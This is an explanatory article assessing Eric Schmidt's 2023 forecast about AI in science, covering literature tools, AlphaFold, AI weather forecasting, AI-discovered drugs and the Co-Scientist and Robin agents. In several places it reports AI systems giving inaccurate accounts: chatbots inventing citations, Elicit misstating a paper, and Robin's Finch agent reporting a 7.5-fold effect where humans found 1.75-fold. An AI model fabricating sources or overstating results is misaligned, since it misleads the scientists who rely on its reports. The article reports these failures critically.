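# Eric Schmidt's 2023 forecast that AI will transform how science is done

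## What Schmidt predicted in 2023

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. He and his wife, Wendy, now fund scientific research through their philanthropies. In early July 2023, MIT Technology Review published his essay "This is how AI will transform the way science gets done". In it he predicted that scientists would keep the five steps most people learn at school (background research, hypothesis, experiment, data analysis and conclusion), but that artificial intelligence (AI) would change how they carry out each one. Inside the Next Transition's blog post *Reimagining Science* (10 July 2023) quotes Schmidt's hope for "breakthroughs that would otherwise take decades". The news site Semafor quoted his expectation that science would become "in some ways unrecognizable".

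### What AI could do for science in mid-2023

Schmidt wrote about two technologies that work quite differently. A specialised model learns one scientific task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or next week's weather, from data for that task. A large language model (LLM) is trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions, write code and plan tasks. LLMs had become famous only in November 2022, with ChatGPT.

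Specialised models had the longer record, and they make up most of the examples of working AI that the Argentine newspaper El Cronista lists from Schmidt's essay. Nvidia was building Earth-2, a simulated copy of the planet, around a weather model called FourCastNet. Researchers had used AI to find an antibiotic against a bacterium on the World Health Organization's list of drug-resistant threats. A system from Google DeepMind had controlled the plasma (superheated gas) in a nuclear fusion experiment. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 523 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them for radiology. The overview *AI for Science* (March 2023) adds more modest uses, such as reconstructing past climates and diagnosing sick farm animals sooner.

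LLMs were newer to the laboratory, and the evidence about them was mixed. In May 2023 Andrew White, a University of Rochester professor who applies AI to chemistry, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 could do complex chemistry tasks "purely from English instructions". That same month, a lawyer submitted a brief to a Manhattan court that was largely written by ChatGPT and cited cases that did not exist.

Laboratory robots had also begun to choose some of their own experiments. Michigan Engineering (2023) described BacterAI, a system that works out which of the 20 amino acids a species of bacterium needs in order to grow. Each amino acid can be present or absent, so there are just over a million possible combinations (2^20). BacterAI tested hundreds a day in a closed loop, using each day's results to choose the next day's batch without a person deciding. After nine days its predictions were right 90%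 of the time, though it had tried less than one per cent of the combinations.

Schmidt's best evidence came from specialised models, but most of his predictions depended on LLMs and robots. A reader can accept his accounts of the antibiotic and the plasma and still doubt that an LLM will guide physicists on where to look next.

### The forecast, step by step

Schmidt described AI as already changing background research. His examples were PaperQA and Elicit, tools in which an LLM searches databases of articles and writes summaries with citations, which he called "succinct and accurate". Two economists, Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk, disputed this in June 2024 in *Why AI can’t replace science*, carried by Fast Company Middle East. They cited the Manhattan lawyer who relied on a chatbot's invented citations, and argued that people who know the facts do not need an LLM and people who don't cannot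 trust one. The example applies less well to Elicit, which, according to an OECD book chapter, looks for real papers in a scholarly database and splits the review into smaller tasks such as searching, classifying and summarising. That makes invented papers much less likely, but it does not guarantee the accuracy Schmidt claimed for the summaries.

Schmidt's boldest claim was about forming hypotheses. He thought LLMs could "predict the next big discovery in physics or biology" because they build sentences and paragraphs by predicting one word after another, which he thought suited "science's hierarchical structure". The argument is thin. Presumably the idea is that knowledge has layers as text does, with small findings adding up to large ones, so a system good at continuing text may also be good at continuing science. But big discoveries are often big because hardly anyone expected them, while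 specialists already half expect a likely continuation of the existing literature.

Smith and Funk went further, arguing that an LLM does not know what words mean or how they relate to the world, so finding patterns in text is nothing like foreseeing a discovery. That seems too dismissive. If an LLM proposes an unpublished mechanism and an experiment then confirms it, a biologist has little reason to care what the model understood. The ability of LLMs to foresee discoveries should be judged by how often their predictions prove correct.

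Schmidt also made a more modest claim about hypotheses. El Cronista reports that he said AI can loosen the constraints and biases under which scientists work and let them try riskier ideas. For that, AI would only need to reduce what scientists lose when a risky idea fails.

For the experiment, Schmidt predicted that much of science will "eventually" happen at self-driving labs. A self-driving lab joins automated equipment to software that reads each result and chooses the next experiment. NC State's *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) adds refining hypotheses and collaboration between research groups to the aims of such labs. Schmidt said that they were already emerging, and named the companies Emerald Cloud Lab and Artificial, and Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. His list doesn't separate self-driving labs from cloud labs, where scientists send instructions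 remotely to automated equipment that need not choose anything. A cloud lab can be very convenient without being a step towards a machine that decides what to test. People in the field were well aware of what self-driving labs lacked. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (2023), a paper from April of that year with a co-author at Argonne, discusses their open challenges.

Analysis and conclusion, the last two steps, involve the same labs. 21st Century Tech's *Conversations About AI*, a blog summary of the essay, describes people devising the experiments at first, AI devising them later, and publishable results at the end. To do this, the software has to act as an agent, meaning an LLM set up to pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as search, code or lab equipment. This goes far beyond BacterAI, which ran a daily loop on one fixed question, whether bacteria grow on a given mixture.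 To reach a publishable conclusion, a person or the software must also decide which question deserves an answer, and whether an odd reading is a finding or the result of a dirty flask. Odd readings are hardest to judge in a wet lab, where the work involves physical chemicals, cells or tissues and much can go wrong that no computer records.

Schmidt took the steps one at a time, but the slowest step limits how much it helps to speed up the rest. An LLM that produces a thousand good hypotheses a week does little for a group that can test only five. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This would be expected if Schmidt's second step had become faster and the third had not kept up.

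### Peer review, replication and jobs

Some of the predictions concern science as an institution. One is that AI could become better than people at peer review, in which other specialists judge a paper before a journal accepts it. 21st Century Tech argues that reviewers often know the author, while an AI has no friends to favour. But acquaintance is only one source of bias. A model trained on the existing literature may well prefer work that resembles it, which would make it a poor reviewer of bold ideas.

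The blog cites a 2016 survey in *Nature* of 1,576 researchers, more than 70% of whom said they had failed to reproduce published results. Schmidt expected AI to improve replication, the repeating of experiments to see whether a result holds, and so to create "a greater trust in science".

Schmidt thought AI would open research to more people, including amateurs, because it lets them do more with "less time, less education, less equipment". He did not expect it to replace scientists.

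Schmidt did not specify how to test these predictions. The right-hand column below lists the minimum that would have to happen for each to come true.

| Claim | Date attached | What would count as its coming true |
|---|---|---|
| LLM tools write accurate, cited summaries of the literature | "Already" in 2023 | Checks by specialists find no more errors than in summaries by people |
| LLMs predict the next big discovery in physics or biology | None ("could") | An LLM proposes an idea before people publish it, experiments confirm it, and specialists rate it as major |
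| Scientists try riskier hypotheses | None | Research groups test more long shots than before |
| Self-driving labs do much of science | "Eventually" | A large share of new experimental results comes from labs that choose their own next experiment |
| AI devises experiments and produces publishable results | None, only "later" than human-devised ones | A journal accepts a result for which AI chose and interpreted the experiments |
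| AI reviews papers better than people do | None ("could") | AI reviews find more real faults than human reviews of the same papers |
| AI makes results more reproducible | None | Repeat experiments succeed more often than before |
| Scientists keep their jobs and more people join in | None | Employment in research holds up, and people without the usual training contribute results |

### The conditions

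The middle column is nearly empty because Schmidt gave few dates, and he gave no probabilities. A forecast that gives an event a 70% chance by the end of 2026 can be scored when that year ends, but a forecast that it will happen "eventually" has no deadline. Readers can check which of Schmidt's claims have come true so far, but they can't score them as they would dated forecasts, and a claim that has not come true by 2026 has not necessarily failed.

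The forecast is also conditional. Schmidt wrote that AI can rewrite the scientific process "if we play our cards right", by which he meant sensible regulation and proper support for innovative uses of AI. This is reasonable advice to governments, but it weakens the forecast, because anyone disappointed with the results can blame the regulation or the funding.

Schmidt's warning about misuse follows from his prediction about access. If AI lets people do advanced work with less education and equipment, it does so for people with bad intentions too, and he called these abilities "a dangerous weapon in the wrong hands". The problem becomes more pressing as more amateurs gain these abilities. He called for well-informed regulation, though that leaves open how regulators could let hobbyists use AI while stopping people who want to cause harm.

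### Schmidt's stake in the forecast

Schmidt was funding the change he predicted. In a 2022 essay for Time, he had already complained that AI was not yet producing regular breakthroughs, and he largely blamed institutions. Universities gave their AI money to single disciplines, and young scientists depended on grants that tied them to expected results. Scientists also needed training to use the tools well. His remedy was a $148 million programme, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral award, for hundreds of young researchers at nine universities.

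In a 2022 essay, Schmidt wrote that changing how we do science "is not primarily about AI" and that it depends on people. Less than a year later, his next essay focused on the AI tools themselves. ChatGPT's release between the two essays may explain most of this change in emphasis.

In August 2023, a month after the MIT Technology Review essay, Semafor reported that Schmidt was building a non-profit organisation for AI in science, modelled on OpenAI and funded mostly with his own money. He had hired Andrew White, the chemistry professor, and Samuel Rodriques, who ran a biotechnology laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London. The organisation became FutureHouse, which presented its plans on 1 November in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023). It would first build tools that summarise papers and answer scientific questions, and one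 day an "AI scientist". These plans are close to the first steps in Schmidt's essay. According to the slides *Automating Literature Research*, Rodriques and White also co-wrote a 2024 paper on PaperQA, one of the two literature tools that Schmidt had praised.

Schmidt's funding of AI research should count somewhat against his forecast, though less than if he had been selling shares. FutureHouse is a non-profit, though Semafor noted that it could own valuable inventions or spin off companies. A funder also hears early about work that outsiders have not seen. But someone who has staked money and reputation on a technology is unlikely to dwell on how it might disappoint, and a disinterested judge would be most useful for assessing the claim that LLM summaries were already accurate. Schmidt's giving also extends beyond AI. *Braver, Newer Science* (Mahesh, 2025) listed work on bioreactors and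 space observatories among the interests of Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that he and his wife founded in 2024.

### What Schmidt has said since

Schmidt is no less confident in his later statements, and he adds hardly any dates. *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), a web page about his May 2026 speech at the University of Arizona, quotes him as saying that AI is "already accelerating research" at a rate unimaginable five years earlier. In an interview with Bilawal Sidhu, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he cited AlphaGo, a program that in 2016 found a move in the board game Go that no one had seen in 2,500 years of play. The move is a good example of a machine producing something new, but it is a less useful guide to biology, where there are seldom set rules or an undisputed winner.

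Schmidt's main revision to the forecast came in August 2026, again in MIT Technology Review. *AI for science needs reasoning, not just data* (Schmidt and Mahesh, 2026) argues that AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, is a poor template for the rest of science. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that researchers had measured over 53 years, at a cost of roughly $21 billion, with a technique that gives unusually repeatable results. Most fields have nothing comparable, and their results are harder to repeat because cell lines drift, chemicals contain impurities and the humidity in the lab changes. Schmidt and Mahesh expect the necessary conditions to take "decades, not years" to develop in fields other than weather forecasting, much of genomics and a few areas of chemistry.

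This is the closest Schmidt has come to giving a timetable, and it applies to the route he expects to be slow. He now expects agents to be the faster route. They still make things up, show inconsistent judgement and cannot work unsupervised for long, but Schmidt and Mahesh write that these barriers "will fall away", without saying when. They now treat the specialised models that supplied much of the evidence in 2023 as a limited case, and the forecast depends more openly on LLMs.

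The promise about replication also appears again, this time with an explanation of how it would work. Agents log every move, so another laboratory can repeat the method exactly. This is persuasive for work done entirely on a computer. In a wet lab, it faces the difficulty Schmidt and Mahesh raised about copying AlphaFold, because the agent's log will not show that the cells had drifted or that the air was damp that week unless somebody thought to measure it.

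## Models that predict protein structures, weather and drug candidates

AlphaFold is still the best example of AI solving a scientific problem that people had failed to solve for decades, though it may be a poor template for other fields, as Schmidt and Mahesh now argue. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from a gene. Kohli (2026), the Google DeepMind vice president who set up its science programme, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

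### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts with a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain. It searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The table helps predict the protein's shape because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. If positions 30 and 90 touch, for example, a mutation that puts a bulkier amino acid at 30 may stop the protein folding properly unless a smaller one appears at 90. So when two columns change together across many species, the positions are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

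The network also keeps a square grid that holds, for every pair of positions, an estimate of how the two sit relative to each other. In each of 48 rounds of processing, the network uses the table and the grid to refine each other. Part of this work compares positions in threes, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.

Another part of the network turns the grid into a 3D structure. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and shifts and rotates them into place over eight rounds. The program then feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process a few times. It outputs 3D coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score for each amino acid. The network learned how to interpret the evolutionary clues by training on structures that researchers had already measured.

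### What the prediction contests found

The best evidence on accuracy comes from CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. Experimenters provide the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. This is an unusually good test because the groups cannot tune their models to unpublished structures.

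The first AlphaFold came top in 2018 but, as Kohli admits, was not accurate enough to be useful. With AlphaFold 2, in 2020, the median score of the best predictions for single proteins rose above 90 out of 100. The score averages the shares of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom.)

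Scores for single proteins have hardly moved since. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers' overview of the 2024 contest, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) think this is because most predictions already match experiment as closely as measurement error allows. For three targets, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest improvements to the measured structures. Large proteins are still harder to predict. Of the 54 proteins and parts of proteins in the test, 21 had a best score below 90, and 18 of those came from chains of at least 500 amino acids.

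Predictions are less reliable when several molecules fit together. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, a paper on the same contest, calls this problem unsolved and reports that more than 30% of the targets were very hard, with each group getting only about a quarter of those right. Antibodies, which are among the most useful proteins in medicine, were especially difficult to predict when bound to their target molecules, and the way AlphaFold works suggests why. The body makes a new antibody within weeks by shuffling and mutating its own genes, while the virus it binds to has evolved separately. The two have no long shared history in which a change in one led to a change in the other, so the table of relatives gives no clue to where they touch.

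AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, also accepts DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Instead of using the rigid pieces, it starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step, a method also used in image generators. Kohli writes that it "accurately showed" how proteins interact with these other molecules. In the contest, however, Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe a small improvement over AlphaFold 2, and according to *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, AlphaFold 3's advantage on protein complexes disappears if AlphaFold 2 makes a very large number of attempts.

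In 2024, AI methods predicted the structures of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, no better than older methods did, and almost every prediction was poor unless someone had already measured a related structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mainly blame the small number of known RNA structures. This supports Schmidt and Mahesh's view that AlphaFold's success depended on an exceptional collection of data, because RNA is about as close to proteins as a new problem could be, and AI methods still did poorly without enough examples.

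### Universities and companies

University groups have done well where companies published their designs. The best entrant in 2024, on both single proteins and complexes, was Yang-Server, an academic program. It ran versions of AlphaFold on more carefully assembled tables of related sequences and scored slightly higher than AlphaFold 3.

AlphaFold 3 was harder to build on because DeepMind first offered it only through a website, and later released the code for non-commercial use. Academic groups began rebuilding it. Tamarind Bio's catalogue of tools, *Structure Prediction*, lists Boltz-2, which began at MIT, as a reproduction of AlphaFold 3. *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) reports that a consortium of academic and industry groups released OpenFold3, an open-source model, in October 2025.

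By 2026 some open models had overtaken AlphaFold3. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* describes tests in which ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE all beat it. Tamarind sells access to models like these, so it has a reason to promote them, but the post also warns that many earlier claims of this kind failed under independent testing. Most of the claims came from companies, according to the post, so open models don't always come from academic labs.

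Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug design, announced in February 2026 that its new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how small molecules fit into unfamiliar proteins. The company has kept the system private, so academics cannot properly check this result or build on the model.

Universities also depend on companies for computing power. In October 2026 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released a model, developed with Nvidia, for creating proteins with specific jobs. The institute's director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators. He called a computing grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive "transformational" (Stiffler, 2026, *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model*). A public supercomputer can also provide this computing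 power. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report from China's Xinhua news agency, Mao and Yang (2026) write that Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 protein structure prediction contest, including one for antibody complexes. The information came from the centre itself, and a ranking doesn't show whether antibody predictions have become accurate enough to rely on.

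General-purpose agents cannot yet replace these specialised models. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked leading coding agents to predict structures within fixed time limits. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. Structure models, by contrast, have long given fairly reliable estimates of their own accuracy. Biologists need these estimates nearly as much as the predictions themselves, because they have to decide which predictions to trust.

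### A thousand weather forecasts instead of fifty

Weather forecasting is one of the few fields that Schmidt and Mahesh exempt from their warning about data. A conventional forecast starts with the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. FourCastNet, the model behind Nvidia's Earth-2, also starts with current conditions, in the form of global maps of quantities such as wind, temperature and pressure. But it predicts the maps six hours later using typical patterns learned from decades of past weather. It then uses each prediction to make the next, extending the forecast to days or weeks.

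AI weather forecasting takes very little computing. Nvidia's *AI, Digital Twins to Unleash Next Wave of Climate Research Innovation* reports making 1,000 forecasts of 21 days each in a tenth of the time one used to take, or 10,000 times faster per forecast. Nvidia sells chips used for AI, and its showcase was a past event, a 2018 heatwave in North Africa. Still, nobody seriously disputes that AI forecasts need far less computing than conventional ones.

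Forecasters' measurements of the atmosphere are never exact, and small errors grow. They therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points, called an ensemble, and count how many runs produce, say, a flood. Schmidt expected AI to produce thousands of predictions where current systems produce 50, according to CXOToday's *Climate Modeling and AI*.

A weather model is much more likely to show a rare disaster in at least one of 1,000 runs than in one of 50. Suppose a heatwave has a 1% chance of happening, and each run independently has a 1% chance of showing it. The chance that all 50 runs miss it is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%. With 1,000 runs, that chance falls to 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

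The larger ensemble also gives a better estimate of the risk. Fifty runs can't produce an estimate of 1%, because one run out of 50 is already 2%, and they usually give zero. A thousand runs will typically include between 7 and 13 heatwaves, an estimate close enough to the truth to help a city decide whether to prepare.

All of this assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Suppose the heatwave has a 1% chance, but the model produces it in only 0.1% of runs. A thousand runs will then contain about one heatwave, and 10,000 runs about ten. The extra runs reduce random error, but the estimate stays near 0.1% because every run shares the same fault.

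AI weather models may forecast extreme events poorly, because such events are rare in the records they learn from and a model trained to minimise its average error tends to produce moderate forecasts. Checking the calibration of forecasts for rare events also takes a long time. If a perfectly calibrated model gives an event a 1% chance on 100 separate occasions, there is still a 37% chance that the event never happens.

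Weather services have nevertheless adopted AI quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies national weather services across Europe, began running an AI model alongside its conventional one in February 2025. The centre reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a model that uses 0.3% of the computing of its conventional equivalent. NOAA said the first version predicted the paths of tropical storms better but their intensity worse, a weakness one would expect with extremes.

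The European centre's AI ensemble started with 51 forecasts and NOAA's with 31, similar in size to the conventional ensembles they run beside. Schmidt was right that AI forecasts would need little computing power, but at launch neither agency used the computing power saved to run the thousands of forecasts he expected.

AI forecasts are also reaching the public outside Europe and the US. According to a Google-affiliated article in Fortune (2026), India's government has sent alerts based on AI monsoon predictions to 38 million farmers to help them decide when to plant. How useful the alerts are to a farmer depends on how often the rain arrives when predicted.

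### From antibiotic candidates to drugs in trials

The antibiotic that Schmidt cited in 2023 was almost certainly abaucin, which researchers at McMaster University and MIT reported that May. They exposed *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes hard-to-treat hospital infections, to about 7,500 chemicals and recorded which ones stopped it growing. They used the results to train a model to estimate from a molecule's structure whether it would work as an antibiotic. The researchers then ran the model on 6,680 other compounds and tested 240 of them in the lab. Abaucin was the best of these, and it controlled wound infections in mice.

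A team at MIT had used a similar method in 2019 to find halicin, an abandoned diabetes treatment that also kills drug-resistant bacteria. Kohli writes that the search took "just hours". In both cases, AI saved the researchers from testing thousands of compounds by hand. But neither experiment could show that the drug is safe and effective in people, and finding that out takes most of the time and money in drug development.

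No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). But the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs approved by 9 October. The table shows three of the most advanced candidates that could arguably be called AI-discovered, using details from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November.

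| Drug and condition | Stage | Patients and results | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis (Takeda) | FDA review | In two phase 3 trials, 69–71% had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, against 11–13% on placebo | Machine learning and physics simulation helped to assess over 13,000 compounds |
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring (Insilico Medicine) | Phase 3, started September 2026 | 71 patients in phase 2a; about 320 planned for phase 3 | Generative AI found both the target and the molecule |
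| GB-0895, for severe asthma (Generate Biomedicines) | Phase 3, started January 2026 | Two trials planned, with 786 people each; main results expected from late 2028 | AI optimised an antibody |

Zasocitinib has by far the best evidence that it works. Takeda has results from nearly 3,000 patients. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved pill that acts on the same protein, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14% on Sotyktu (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027.

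It is less clear whether approval would count as a success for AI, because zasocitinib acts on a protein that drug companies already knew about and much of its design relied on conventional physics simulation. Even the head of research at Nimbus, which discovered the drug, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". IntuitionLabs presumably applies a stricter definition of an AI drug, since it calls rentosertib the most advanced case although zasocitinib is a stage ahead.

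Rentosertib is the better test of Schmidt's optimism because AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. After 12 weeks, lung capacity rose on average by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. This is encouraging for a disease that normally gets steadily worse. However, the 71 patients were split between a placebo and three dosing schedules, about 18 to a group, and a few unusual patients can shift the average of a group that small. The phase 3 trial will follow its patients for a year, with main results expected in October 2029.

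Success in early trials is weak evidence that AI finds better drugs. AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dosage, but Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage may not last. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of all drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3, so roughly 6–7% of drugs that enter trials get through all three. If every AI drug passed phase 1 and then did no better than usual, that share would rise only to 8–10%. Some AI drugs don't get past early trials, such as a candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that Verge Genomics identified using AI.

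Faster searching can't shorten clinical trials. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and even with good results and a priority review, it could not reach American patients before 2027. Even if AI had found the compound in an afternoon, most of those seven years would still have been spent testing it in people.

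## Language models that read papers and propose hypotheses

The models used to find abaucin and forecast the weather are each built for one kind of question, and a person has to decide that the question is worth asking. Schmidt hoped LLMs would help people decide by reading far more papers than anyone could and suggesting what to test next.

### Reading the literature

Schmidt's praise for PaperQA and Elicit in 2023 was premature. PaperQA searches for papers, cuts them into passages, uses an LLM to score each passage's relevance to the question, and writes an answer with citations from the best ones. FutureHouse, a non-profit that Schmidt funds, used it to write an article on each of the roughly 20,000 human genes. According to FutureHouse's *PaperQA2*, these articles were less accurate on average than the existing Wikipedia articles. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, guessed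 in an early review that Elicit's answers were about 70% "accurate", and found a few cases where it made up what a paper said.

The successor, PaperQA2, did much better. In a blind comparison, biologists judged its summaries more accurate than Wikipedia's. It also matched or beat subject experts at finding facts in papers, summarising them and spotting contradictions, even though the experts had internet access and no time limit. FutureHouse ran these tests on its own product, but they match Schmidt's claim fairly well.

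In one test, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, invented 78–90% of its citations when it had no search tool, while a system that drew on a database of real papers cited them about as accurately as experts did. An article in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, cites research that found fabricated references in published papers, which suggests that many people still use models without such a database.

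Elicit now offers to search, screen and extract data from up to 500 papers for a systematic review, which aims to find every relevant study on a question. The UBC Wiki page on Elicit, written for health librarians, warns that LLMs give answers without showing how they searched for sources. Without seeing the search, a reviewer can't tell which studies it missed.

### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks ideas

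Google's Co-Scientist starts with a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. In Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system consists of several agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 model, which repeat four steps:

1. One agent searches the web for papers and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by writing out a debate between imaginary experts.
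2. Another reviews the drafts. It discards obvious failures, searches the literature to see whether each idea is new, and breaks hypotheses into assumptions that it checks separately.
3. A third runs a tournament, in which an LLM compares hypotheses two at a time and picks the better one.
4. A fourth writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately departing from the winners. These don't replace the old ones but have to compete against them.

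Another agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. The literature search in the second step is essential for judging novelty. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewing agent ideas that had already been published, it rated their novelty at an average of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess, so a good hypothesis that arrives late can climb quickly. Each new hypothesis starts with 1200 points. If hypothesis A has a rating of R_A and its opponent has R_B, A's expected chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A new hypothesis facing one rated 1400 therefore has a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%. Suppose a match can move a rating by at most 32 points, a common choice in chess. If the new hypothesis wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or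 about 24 points, and its opponent loses the same number. If it loses, it drops 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points.

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses Co-Scientist produced later had higher ratings than the earlier ones. The ratings come from a tournament in which an LLM decides the matches, and an idea can win by being better written, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes tournaments like this as "one model grading another".

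Gottweis and colleagues asked human experts to rank Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three ordinary LLMs on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But four systems ranked at random would average 2.5 each, so the experts' preference was slight.

### How Robin works

FutureHouse's Robin covers more of the research process, because it also analyses the results of experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. They gave Robin the name of the disease. Its search agent, built on PaperQA2, reviewed 151 papers, and Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage. An LLM judge compared the mechanisms in pairs and favoured one involving the cells that support the retina. These cells normally swallow debris, and Robin suggested looking for drugs that make them swallow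 more.

Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in another tournament. The tournament used the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates every candidate's strength from all the results together, whereas Elo updates ratings after each match. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. However, the team had used the experts' comparisons to write the judge's instructions, so some agreement was to be expected.

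People tested the top candidates on cells and uploaded the measurements. An agent called Finch wrote and ran code to analyse them. Because Finch can reach different answers from the same data, Robin can run it ten times and look for a consensus. One compound, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes the compound affected, and then a second list of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

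*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) overstates the AI's role when it calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". People chose the disease, wrote detailed instructions for Finch, and replaced the material that Robin proposed for the cells to swallow with fluorescent beads that were easier to get. Robin was also less free than the word "agent" suggests. It used its tools in nearly the same order every time, so the team rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps.

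Finch's analysis also needed checking. In the 2025 preprint, Finch calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a later summary of the work, gives Finch's figure as 1.89. Both analyses showed an increase, but a biologist would treat a 7.5-fold effect very differently from one below twofold.

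### What happened in the laboratory

*Nature* published papers on both systems on 19 May 2026. The table shows what happened to the drugs they proposed.

| Disease | System | What people tested | Result in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer | Co-Scientist | 5 drugs that oncologists chose from its top 30 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| The same, but only drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | Co-Scientist | 3 drugs that experts chose from its list | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
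| Liver scarring | Co-Scientist | Drugs aimed at 3 proposed targets | 2 reduced scarring |
| Dry macular degeneration, first round | Robin | Its top 5 candidates, one of them a pair of drugs | Y-27632 increased swallowing |
| Dry macular degeneration, second round | Robin | 10 more drugs | Ripasudil did best |

The leukaemia results look less impressive in detail. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first row, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients, though Co-Scientist suggested giving it at an earlier stage of the disease. KIRA6, the success in the second row, halved the survival of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the non-leukaemia comparison cells needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so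 a dose strong enough to halve their survival would reduce the survival of the comparison cells even more.

The liver experiment at least made the right kind of comparison, between Co-Scientist's choices and a human's. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the Co-Scientist paper, chose two drugs himself after reviewing the literature. Neither worked, while two of Co-Scientist's three did. With only five drugs in all, luck could easily explain the difference.

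Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA carry resistance between species of bacteria. Before publishing the answer, they put the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations. The top-ranked one matched the team's own finding that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses, which let it enter different species. Some of the groundwork was already public, since a 2023 paper from the same group had reported that these pieces of DNA take viral tails. Co-Scientist still had to infer that using tails from different viruses would explain the range of hosts. That inference was useful, but it was a smaller step than the decade of work suggests.

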